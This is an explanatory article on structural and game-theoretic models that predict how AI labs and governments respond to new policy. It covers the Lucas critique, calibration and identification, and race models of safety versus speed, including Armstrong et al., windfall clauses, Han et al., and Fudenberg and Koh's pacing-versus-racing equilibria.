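# Structural and game-theoretic models of AI developers and states for predicting policy response

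## How models built on goals are meant to predict responses to policy

Structural and game-theoretic models of AI policy are mathematical models that represent AI companies and governments as agents with goals, and use those goals to predict how they would respond to a rule that nobody has tried. The companies, known in the field as labs, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The rules range from liability for accidents to bans on selling advanced chips abroad. Economists developed the method in the middle of the twentieth century to forecast the effects of new taxes and other measures.

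Every such model starts from an objective, which is what the modeller assumes an agent is trying to maximise, such as profit or survival for a lab or national security for a government. The modeller adds the constraints the agent works under, such as its budget, the law and the moves open to its rivals, and computes the agent's best choice. To forecast the effect of a new law, the modeller changes the constraints and computes again. This method is attractive because many proposed AI policies have no track record, but it is risky because nobody can observe an agent's objective directly.

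Suppose a lab has spent 10 units of money on safety every year for several years, and a government is about to pass a liability law that will quadruple the lab's losses from any accident. How much will the lab spend on safety next year?

### Extending the record

The quickest forecast is that the lab will stay at its steady 10 a year. This forecast uses a reduced-form relation, a statistical pattern in past behaviour that the forecaster estimates without modelling the objectives behind it. A finding that labs put a fixed share of revenue into safety would be another such relation.

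Predicting from past responses is often good enough. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, the economist James Heckman (1999) compares forecasting the effects of a policy that has been in force before to looking up a number in a table. The forecaster allows for changed circumstances and predicts that what happened last time will happen again. But the lab in the example has only ever faced one level of liability, so there is no record of how it responds to a different one.

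In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why an extrapolation can fail here even if the relation behind it has fitted the past perfectly. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique. Its target was the large statistical models of national economies with which economists of the time compared tax and monetary policies. In outline, such a model is one equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

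Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and used it to predict the result of a new path for x. That works only if θ stays the same when x changes, and Lucas saw no reason why it should. The numbers in θ summarise decisions that people based on their expectations. A new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so people decide differently and θ changes.

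Lucas showed how large the error can be using the investment tax credit, a tax reduction for firms that buy equipment, which governments used to raise investment in a slump. The best estimates of the day treated every credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to lapse has an extra reason to buy now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that governments introduce often and always withdraw quickly, the ratio was about 7. The model was deliberately simple and had firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected a more realistic lag to lower the 4.5 somewhat.

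His better-known case is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When sellers see the price in their own market rise, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce a little more. As long as average inflation stays steady, unexpectedly high prices reliably go with high output. But if a government permanently raises inflation to exploit this link, sellers come to expect the higher inflation, and output returns to its trend.

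Lucas thought these models were very good at short-term forecasting, but he argued that this success has no bearing on whether they can compare policies. Similarly, a person's good record of guessing what labs will do next quarter is little evidence that they can predict what labs would do under a new liability law.

How much the critique matters in a given case is an empirical question. Heckman thought the evidence that changes in policy had shifted the numbers in fitted macroeconomic models was "at best mixed". Xu (2026) gives cleaner but more artificial evidence from machine learning in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*. (DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, a family of structural models that central banks use.) Xu trained neural networks to predict the next state of simulated economies. The networks did well under conditions like those in their training data, but after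 extreme shocks their errors were up to about 40 times as large. Xu then trained the same networks on data that the structural equations had generated under other policy rules. Where a changed rule pushed the economy outside its old range, this cut the error by a factor of 10 to 280. But Xu's economies obey structural equations by construction, so the result illustrates Lucas's mechanism without showing that real firms behave this way.

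### Recomputing behaviour

Lucas wrote that others, particularly Jacob Marschak, had anticipated most of his criticisms. The remedy also predates Lucas's critique, and according to Heckman, its clearest statement is an essay Marschak published in 1953.

Marschak's standard case was a tax on a good that no government had ever taxed, so no record exists of how its market behaves under a tax. But its price has risen and fallen for other reasons, such as bad harvests, and buyers respond to a higher price in the same way whether a tax or a frost caused it. An economist can therefore use those past movements to work out how buyers and sellers each respond to price. A tax at rate τ changes what buyers pay from P to P(1 + τ), so the economist can put the tax into the equations and solve for the new price and quantity.

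To predict the response to a new policy this way, an economist must know how each side of the market behaves and be able to relate the policy to something that has varied in the past. Heckman stresses the second condition, which people tend to forget. If a government introduced random taxation where there had been no uncertainty, the old data would not help predict the response, however well the economist had estimated everything else.

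A structural model applies this idea generally: it derives behaviour from objectives and constraints, so that the modeller can recompute behaviour under a new policy. For the lab, suppose that it picks its safety spending s to minimise

s + 100/s

where 100/s is the accident loss it expects to bear. Spending 5 would cost it 25 in all, and so would spending 20. Spending 10 costs it 20, which is the minimum (the derivative, 1 − 100/s², is zero at s = 10). So the model reproduces the record. The liability law changes the sum to s + 400/s, and the minimum moves to 20. Extrapolation gave 10, half as much.

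The 20 is a counterfactual, an outcome that a model computes for a policy nobody has tried. It depends on the lab's objective being policy-invariant, which means that it does not change when the policy does. The law turns the 100 into 400, but the lab still minimises the same kind of total. The algebra does not guarantee this, so Xu explicitly assumes that the "deep" parameters (preferences and technology) do not move when the policy rule does. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, points out that a structural relationship, as originally defined, is invariant to some class of policies and supports forecasts only for policies in that class. A lab's objective might stay the same when liability changes but not when the lab is nationalised.

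The lab's response also depends on its beliefs, a point Lucas took further than Marschak. If the lab thinks there is an even chance that courts will never enforce the new law, it expects to lose 250/s, halfway between the old figure and the new one, and it will spend about 15.8. The same law therefore leads to different spending depending on whether the lab expects it to be enforced. Lucas concluded from this sort of reasoning that outsiders can hope to forecast responses to a rule that the government has announced and that people understand, but that no model, present or future, can predict responses to a string of improvised decisions. Forecasters would therefore have very little basis for predicting how labs will respond to a government that regulates them by surprise order.

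When agents affect one another, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two labs both release models without testing them, and each would lose customers if it stopped to test while the other carried on. Releasing untested is then an equilibrium, even if both labs would prefer that both test. A new policy changes what each choice is worth, so the modeller solves for the equilibrium again to predict how the agents will respond.

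Governments also choose their policies, which complicates the remedy. Herschel Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* starts from a finding by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the logic of Lucas's critique also applies to the procedure he and Thomas Sargent recommended. Grossman proposes modelling policy as a choice too, and keeping counterfactuals separate from forecasts. In the liability example, "If liability quadruples, the lab spends 20" is a counterfactual because it takes the law as given. A forecast also has to cover whether the legislature will pass the law, and why. If the legislature acts after a bad accident, some labs will have raised their spending before the vote because they saw the accident too.

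*Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) treats forecasting the effects of policies that nobody has ever experienced as a separate task, one that calls for structural models. According to the paper, methods that take the experiment as their ideal can make such forecasts only through demonstration programmes that put the policy in place. Such a programme is feasible for job training but hard to picture for an international agreement to slow AI development, because a trial that didn't bind the main developers wouldn't test the policy.

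### Where the numbers come from

The 100 in the lab's formula was chosen only to produce 10. Choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces selected targets is called calibration. The targets may themselves be assumptions, as when a modeller sets a government's aversion to risk so that the model matches one expert's guess at the odds of war.

A calibrated model's match to its target data is weak evidence that the model is right. Suppose the lab's expected loss were 500/s² instead of 100/s. The lab would still spend exactly 10 under the old law, so the two formulas fit its spending record equally well. But if the loss quadrupled, the lab would spend 20 under the first formula and about 15.9 under the second. Figures on accident losses could separate the two, since at a spending level of 10 the expected loss is 10 a year under the first formula and 5 under the second, but no such figures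 exist for accidents that have never happened.

Economists estimate a model by inferring its numbers statistically from observed data. With ten years of data on a lab's safety budgets and on insurance premiums that tracked its expected losses, an economist could fit the curve that links the two. Estimation can succeed, even in principle, only if the unknown quantity is identified, meaning that the available data and the model's assumptions together single out one value for it. Five years of constant spending under constant liability do not identify how a lab responds to liability, and neither would fifty, because the data never show what the lab does when liability changes.

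Modellers have to fill the gap with assumptions, some of which no data can test. Attanasio (2018) argues in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* that the results are only as valid as the model and its identifying assumptions, so modellers should set both out openly. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether to rely on such assumptions, partly because parameters that were supposed to stay fixed have often changed.

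Many policy questions need only part of the structure, or some combination of its numbers, a point Heckman calls Marschak's Maxim. In the first formula, spending equals the square root of the number above the s, so quadrupling that number doubles spending. A forecaster who knew this could predict that spending would rise from 10 to 20 without knowing anything about the lab's profits or rivals. Forecasting whether the lab would stay in business under the law would take far more information.

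### A second lab

A second lab has an identical spending record, because its charter fixes the sum at 10 a year. Under the liability law, the first lab raises its spending to 20 and the second still spends 10. Extrapolation correctly predicts only the second lab's spending, and the cost-minimising model correctly predicts only the first's. A structural model therefore improves on extrapolation only if it specifies the lab's objective correctly.

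The forecaster could have told the labs apart beforehand only if liability had changed at some point. If a court ruling had once raised liability from 100 to 144, the first lab would have raised its budget to 12 and the second would have left its budget unchanged. This is Marschak's requirement that something like the new policy must have varied in the past. If liability has always been constant, the budgets are consistent with either explanation, and the forecaster has to rely on other evidence, such as the text of the charter or what the labs say about themselves.

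A forecaster who has read the charter and knows the second lab's objective can still be wrong, because the policy may change that objective. Under the old law the charter cost the lab nothing, since 10 was the cheapest level anyway. Under the new law, sticking to 10 brings the total cost to 50 (10 in spending and 40 in expected losses), when the lab could reduce it to 40. Its directors now have a reason to amend the charter, since doing so could save 10 a year. If they do, and minimise cost from then on, the lab will spend 20, like the first one. The first lab's objective could change as well, for instance if heavier liability drove its owners to sell to someone with other aims.

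A forecaster who applies this method to real labs and governments therefore has to determine what objective each one has, whether its past conduct could have revealed that objective, and whether it would still have that objective once the policy was in force.

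## Early race models: trading safety for speed

A race model is a game in which agents gain by being first and can move faster by taking more risk. In the early race models, each lab's objective is assumed rather than inferred from data, and the results are derived from that assumption. The resulting policy advice depends on the assumed objective, and in several cases a small change to it reverses the advice.

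### Leads and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety level 0.2, which scores 0.5.

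The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore determines how a team weighs winning against avoiding a disaster. The payoffs have no separate term for money.

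Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, which would give the runner-up a payoff of just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore prefers to lose as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying ahead, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. For two leads and two levels of enmity this gives:

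| Lead Δ | Enmity e = 0.5 | Enmity e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | safety 0.4, disaster 60% | safety 0.2, disaster 80% |
| 0.4 | safety 0.8, disaster 20% | safety 0.4, disaster 60% |

Doubling the lead does as much good as halving the enmity, because only the ratio matters.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. The last case has the simplest equilibrium. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so to suffer a disaster caused by its own cut,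 but cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give:

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more information both make the race more dangerous. The paper describes the effect of information as surprising and calls it an information hazard. Knowing that it is barely ahead gives a team an added reason to cut corners on safety.

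Adding teams or sharing information can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal (μ = 5, with enmity at 0.5), the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability counts for little, and otherwise keeping it secret. A regulator deciding whether labs should disclose their progress to one another would first need to know how much the labs mind losing to each other.

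The advice also assumes that a disaster would harm everyone. If it ruined only the winner's project and left the losers with 1 − e, the runner-up would prefer to lose as long as s − Δ ≤ 1 − e. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 could then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4. Rivals would have less reason to overtake a careless leader because its carelessness would threaten them less.

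Armstrong and colleagues mainly recommend reducing enmity, through trust-building and joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three of their information cases. But enmity is an assumed part of the teams' objective, so the model can show how lower enmity would affect risk but not whether a trust-building programme would lower it.

### Sharing the prize

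A windfall clause is a promise by AI labs to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. It is a more concrete way to weaken the incentive to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this policy to Armstrong and colleagues' model by changing the payoffs.

They use τ for the share of the prize that the winner gives away and add a second kind of enmity, which measures how much a lab minds the money going to those causes. Call it d. At d = 0 a lab values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 the donated money is worth nothing to it. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs become:

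- winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)
- each loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

A lab values the donated part equally whether it wins or loses, so the clause narrows the gap in payoff between winning and losing. Labs then behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Without the clause, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the labs pledge half the prize (τ = 0.5) to causes they mostly like (d = 0.2), effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. The prize is then worth only 0.9 to the leader, but the much higher chance of collecting it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to about 0.65. The runner-up's expected payoff also rises, from 0.20 to about 0.47.

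As in the liability example, the policy changes what each outcome is worth but not what the labs want. Bova and colleagues find that labs often have a reason to sign, and that this reason tends to be stronger in more dangerous races.

Labs that dislike the chosen causes would refuse. At d = 0.9, the same pledge would raise the leader's safety to only 0.44 and cut its expected payoff to about 0.24. If the leader starts at a safety level of 0.4, an acceptable clause exists only if d is at most about 0.71.

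The result depends even more on why labs mind losing. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided like money. But a lab, or a government behind it, might mind losing because a rival would control the technology, and the rival's donations would then do little to make up for the loss. If the donations left the payoff from losing at 0.5, the pledge would raise safety from 0.4 to only 0.45, rather than to 0.72.

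Labs must also believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They argue that the large potential gains from a clause give labs a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, and that labs will rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. This argument covers only the period before a lab wins, because the winner no longer needs the clause to restrain its rivals and would lose money by keeping its promise.

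### When a safety rule helps

Labs in the other early race models calculate their rivals' best replies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread through a population as players imitate more successful ones. At the imitation strength used in most of its examples, a lab copies another whose payoff is 10 higher with a probability of about 73%, and one with an equal payoff with a probability of 50%. Labs seek higher payoffs from sales and from winning the race, but they do so by imitation, without looking ahead.

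Two labs race through W rounds of development. In each round they share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A lab that plays Safe pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while a lab that plays Unsafe pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. (In this model s stands for speed, not safety.) With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, one round pays:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
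|---|---|---|
| Lab plays Safe | b/2 − c = 1.0 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Lab plays Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2.0 |

Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe labs earn more than two safe ones. Within a round, then, there is no reason to be safe. The reason comes from the risk of a setback: a lab that cuts corners throughout loses everything it has earned with probability p. Against that, the first lab to finish wins a large prize B, and unsafe labs finish sooner. (The full model also includes a chance that someone detects an unsafe lab, which then earns nothing in that round. The table sets this chance to zero.)

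Han and colleagues' examples often use a prize of 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market benefit. Two safe labs split it and average 51 each per round. The other payoffs depend on the risk of a setback:

| Setback risk p | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe lab against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
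| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 |

At a risk of 0.6, two safe labs do better than two unsafe ones, but either could gain by cutting corners while the other stayed safe, leaving the safe lab with a payoff of only 0.6. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads, and all the labs end up worse off than if they had stayed safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and a rule that enforces safety helps there. At a risk of 0.9, safe behaviour spreads without a rule. At 0.2, in what they call the innovation zone, all the labs cut corners and earn more than they would by being safe, so enforcing safety would lower each lab's payoff by about 10.6 a round.

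When the prize dominates, the dilemma zone runs from p = 1 − 1/s to p = 1 − 1/(3s), or from 0.33 to 0.78 at a speed of s = 1.5. With five labs it extends to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a lab that cuts corners and wins.

The advice changes if the prize is far off. Over a million rounds, the same prize is worth 0.01 a round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on the market benefit. Suppose a regulator catches corner-cutting half the time and the setback risk is 0.2. Two unsafe labs would average 1.2 each and two safe labs 1.0, but an unsafe lab facing a safe one would average only 0.96. Labs therefore stay safe, even though they would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this situation should promote risk-taking, for instance through weaker monitoring.

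Where detection is rare, the same conclusion depends on a questionable assumption about who bears the setback risk. One strategy in the model starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move, so it retaliates against an unsafe lab by cutting corners too. The payoff table applies the setback risk to the unsafe lab but not to the retaliating one. Because retaliation carries no such risk, safe behaviour can win out without detection at any setback risk above 0.25, even though the labs would earn more by cutting corners at risks up to 0.5. If the retaliating lab bore the same risk, safe behaviour would win out only above 0.5, which is also where it becomes more profitable for the labs.

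In Han and colleagues' main model, only the unsafe lab suffers the setback. They also test a version in which it destroys the rival's earnings. The zones in the short race stay the same, because a safe lab that is losing to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to destroy. In the long race, sharing the risk removes part of the safe lab's advantage. More labs take risks that raise their average earnings, and Han and colleagues see less need for policy.

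The paper defines social welfare as the labs' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to people outside the race. In the short race with a setback risk of 0.2, cutting corners earns each lab 10.6 more per round than safety does. If each setback also did more than 53 of harm per round to outsiders, which is about what a safe lab earns, total welfare would be higher if the labs chose safety. A regulator that enforced safety would then be helping in a case where the paper warns against interfering.

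*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which the labs do some of the enforcement. A safe lab can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, but this slows the safe lab too. If the penalty is heavy enough to stop both labs, safe behaviour spreads throughout the dilemma zone. Outside that zone, sanctions can suppress innovation that would have left the labs better off. According to the paper, rewarding safe labs with extra speed avoids this problem.

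### The number of labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a newer, more economic version of the advice to have fewer labs. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom".

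Suppose one firm owns all the industry's resources. It gains from speed only because AGI would arrive sooner. If the same resources are split among several firms, each also gains from speed because it might overtake the others, so each puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. With the same total resources, the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in doom.

There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for races over time. If a firm could escape the catastrophe by staying out, it would leave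 a race with negative expected value without being ordered to.

Whether limits on computing power help depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it makes doom more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with two or three labs and help in one with many. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, and that a firm may gain by credibly committing to go slower, since its rivals should then slow down too.

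A year earlier, one of the three authors had published *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a model in which more competitors make the race safer. Each player decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the contest, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it survives and loses, and a positive value π if it wins.

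All players end up with the same restraints, because any player stricter than the least strict one could gain strength by relaxing its restraints, without adding to the risk. The player that values winning most determines how strict the shared restraints are. Persuading the other labs to care more about safety would therefore achieve nothing, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a general fall in enmity always helps.

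In Polborn's model, a single developer is safest and two rivals are generally the worst case, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Players can stay at a given level of restraint only if loosening it further would reduce their chance of survival enough. With π = 1 and a moderately decisive contest, two players can stay only where making the technology 1% looser would cut the chance of survival by at least about 0.17%. For ten players, a cut of about 0.08% is enough, so they can settle at a more cautious level, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins when there are more competitors.

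These models therefore give opposite predictions for a merger that turns five labs into two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) predict a safer race, because in their model safety uses up resources and more labs means less for each. Polborn (2025) predicts a more reckless one, because in that model restraint sacrifices only competitive strength and the total risk depends on the least careful player. Real labs probably face both trade-offs, since safety research takes staff and computing power, while holding back a product mainly means losing market share. Neither model shows which effect is larger.

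Polborn also gives a historical example of how hard it is to identify a player's objective. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. According to his memoir, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending mankind, which corresponds to π = 0 in the model. Compton later said that he would stop only if the odds were worse than about three in a million, and the project went ahead. A forecaster who had taken his first statement as his objective would have predicted that he would stop the project at any risk, however small.

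### Idealised models and practical advice

The modellers are open about how much they leave out. Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements, such as teams with different levels of enmity, but consider the simple model "enough to gain useful insights". Han and colleagues argue that models are necessary because there is so little data on the AI race. They changed "the race for AI supremacy" in their preprint's subtitle to "an Idealised AI Race" in the journal version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which studies how people play such a game, also calls its race "deliberately stylised".

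This is a good defence of the mechanism, because a model needs very little realism to show that labs which all fear a disaster can still race towards one. The defence works less well for the policy advice. Han and colleagues describe their model as "directly useful for policy makers", but their advice requires policy makers to know which zone the race is in. At a speed of 1.5, a safety rule does harm if the setback risk is 0.3 and good if it is 0.4, and nobody has measured that risk to within 0.1. Han and colleagues warn policy makers to check whether the race is in the dilemma zone, but they offer no way of finding out.

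Later work has started to treat the mechanism as settled and estimate its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and presents its contribution as breaking the effect into parts and computing the size of each. This calculation requires numbers for the labs' payoffs, which the early models mostly chose for illustration.

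In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only some forecasts require knowing both the leader's lead and its enmity, which is how much the labs mind losing. A leader with a safety level of 0.4 could have a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, or a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1. A forecaster can predict the effect of the windfall clause without knowing which is true, because pledging half the prize raises safety to 0.72 in both cases. But if a government makes the leader share a technique that cuts its lead by 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 if enmity is 0.5 and to 0.3 if enmity is 1. Predicting the effect of that policy therefore requires separate evidence on enmity.

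## Models of labs that share a risk of catastrophe

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down on condition that its rivals do too. Since late 2025, several economists have modelled labs that share a risk of catastrophe, and some of these models let labs observe and respond to one another. The economists assume that labs pursue profit or something close to it, but disagree about whether labs would ever hold back voluntarily. Most of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what a lab can see and do.

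### Pacing against racing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two labs that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In the model, each lab can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research can cope with, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

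There is no danger while the more advanced lab stays at or below the threshold. When that lab is above it, both labs face a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both labs' profits. Pacing means developing capabilities only as fast as safety advances, at speed g, so two labs that pace along the threshold run no risk.

A lab with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how strongly the lab's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both labs earn more when both advance by the same amount.

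In one of the paper's examples, if a unit of time represents ten years, then α is 0.2 a year, β is 0.1, the labs discount future profit at r = 0.3, and safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5). A constant hazard λ above the threshold simplifies the calculations.

If both labs pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), or 5% a year, with no risk. A stream of profit that grows at 5% and is discounted at 30% is worth

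1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.25 = 4 years of current profit.

If both race, profits grow at α − β, or 10% a year, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so the stream is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.2 + λ).

Comparing the denominators shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), which here is 5% a year.

Racing adds 5 percentage points to annual profit growth, and the labs prefer to race when this gain exceeds the annual risk of catastrophe that racing adds. The discount rate does not affect the comparison.

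| Hazard a year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | racing |
| 7% | 4.0 | 3.7 | racing and pacing |
| 9% | 4.0 | 3.4 | racing and pacing |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | pacing |

If the labs race forever at a hazard of 3% a year, a catastrophe is certain eventually and has a 50% chance of happening within 23 years. Both labs still prefer to race because they would lose only their own profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the labs also cared about the harm to everyone else.

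### Two outcomes from the same objectives

The last column of the table depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Suppose both labs pace, and each will start racing for good as soon as it sees the other break away. A lab that breaks away then gets the payoff from joint racing, so it has no reason to break away if λ is at least 5%. Below 5%, pacing cannot last, because either lab can get at least the joint racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, and that payoff is then higher than the payoff from joint pacing.

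Now suppose instead that each lab expects the other to race no matter what. A lab that is level with such a rival cannot lower the risk by slowing down, because the rival will push past the threshold anyway. Only a lab that is ahead can make a difference, by holding at the threshold until its rival catches up. While it waits it avoids the hazard λ, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 10% a year. Racing therefore remains the best reply as long as

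λ ≤ (1 − g)α, which here is 10% a year.

The two conditions differ by (1 − g)β because a lab that slows down alone is spared none of the damage that the other's progress does to its profit, while labs that slow down together are each spared some of it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version of this example where the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold and the leading lab has a small head start over a rival that always races. The leader's profits are worth 3.45 years of current profit if it races too, and 3.40 if it first waits for the rival to catch up.

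When the hazard is between 5% and 10%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Both labs would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. At a hazard of 7%, a forecaster who knew the labs' profits, discount rates and beliefs about the hazard exactly still couldn't tell from these alone whether they would pace or race. A record of past racing wouldn't settle the question either, because labs that have raced for years may have objectives that would sustain pacing if each came to expect the other to pace.

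A policy's predicted effect can be equally unclear. Suppose a government funds safety research and raises g from 0.5 to 0.6. The range in which both outcomes are possible moves from 5–10% to 4–8%, so at a hazard of 7% the labs may or may not keep racing. If the funding raised g to 0.7, the range would be 3–6%, and at 7% racing by both labs in every situation would no longer be an equilibrium. This result also depends on how the hazard changes with distance from the threshold. If the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises steadily with distance, a race remains possible even when safety research keeps up almost perfectly with racing labs.

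Where the model gives several outcomes, a forecaster can sometimes still put an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe. For labs that start level on the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh calculate a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe by any given date. It holds in every equilibrium, provided that safety advances at more than half the maximum speed and the labs discount the future fairly heavily. They also find equilibria in which patient labs take turns to develop and do better than they would by pacing, so the two outcomes in the table are not a complete list.

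### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat to resume racing works only if labs notice a breach. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. A lab can then race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it gains.

In the example with a hazard of 7%, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit. Breaking away is worth 3.9 under a one-year delay and 4.1 under a three-year delay. The longest delay at which pacing can last is about two years, or about six if the hazard is 9%. Below the 5% cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the delay. With any delay, joint racing is also a possible outcome at every level of hazard, though the paper uses a weaker notion of equilibrium for this case.

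Labs could therefore benefit from letting outsiders report on their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the labs, such as staff from METR, which tests frontier models. Their calculation assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until the lab deploys it. If an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe, the lab would be raising the hazard before its rival could respond.

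Two months earlier, the same economists had published *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model in which better monitoring can make matters worse. Each of two labs advances at full speed until it stops for good. Only developing new capabilities creates danger, so the danger ends once both labs have stopped. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point at which a lab would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. At that point, either lab can stop first, knowing that the other will then stop too.

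When news travels slowly, a lab that stops first falls behind because its rival doesn't know it has stopped and keeps racing. In the paper's main example, a catastrophe arrives after one period of racing on average. Stopping together at once is worth 10 periods of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1.2. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, because the rival then has less than a 1 in 16 chance of hearing it before the catastrophe. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so labs that trust each other need only very crude monitoring in this example.

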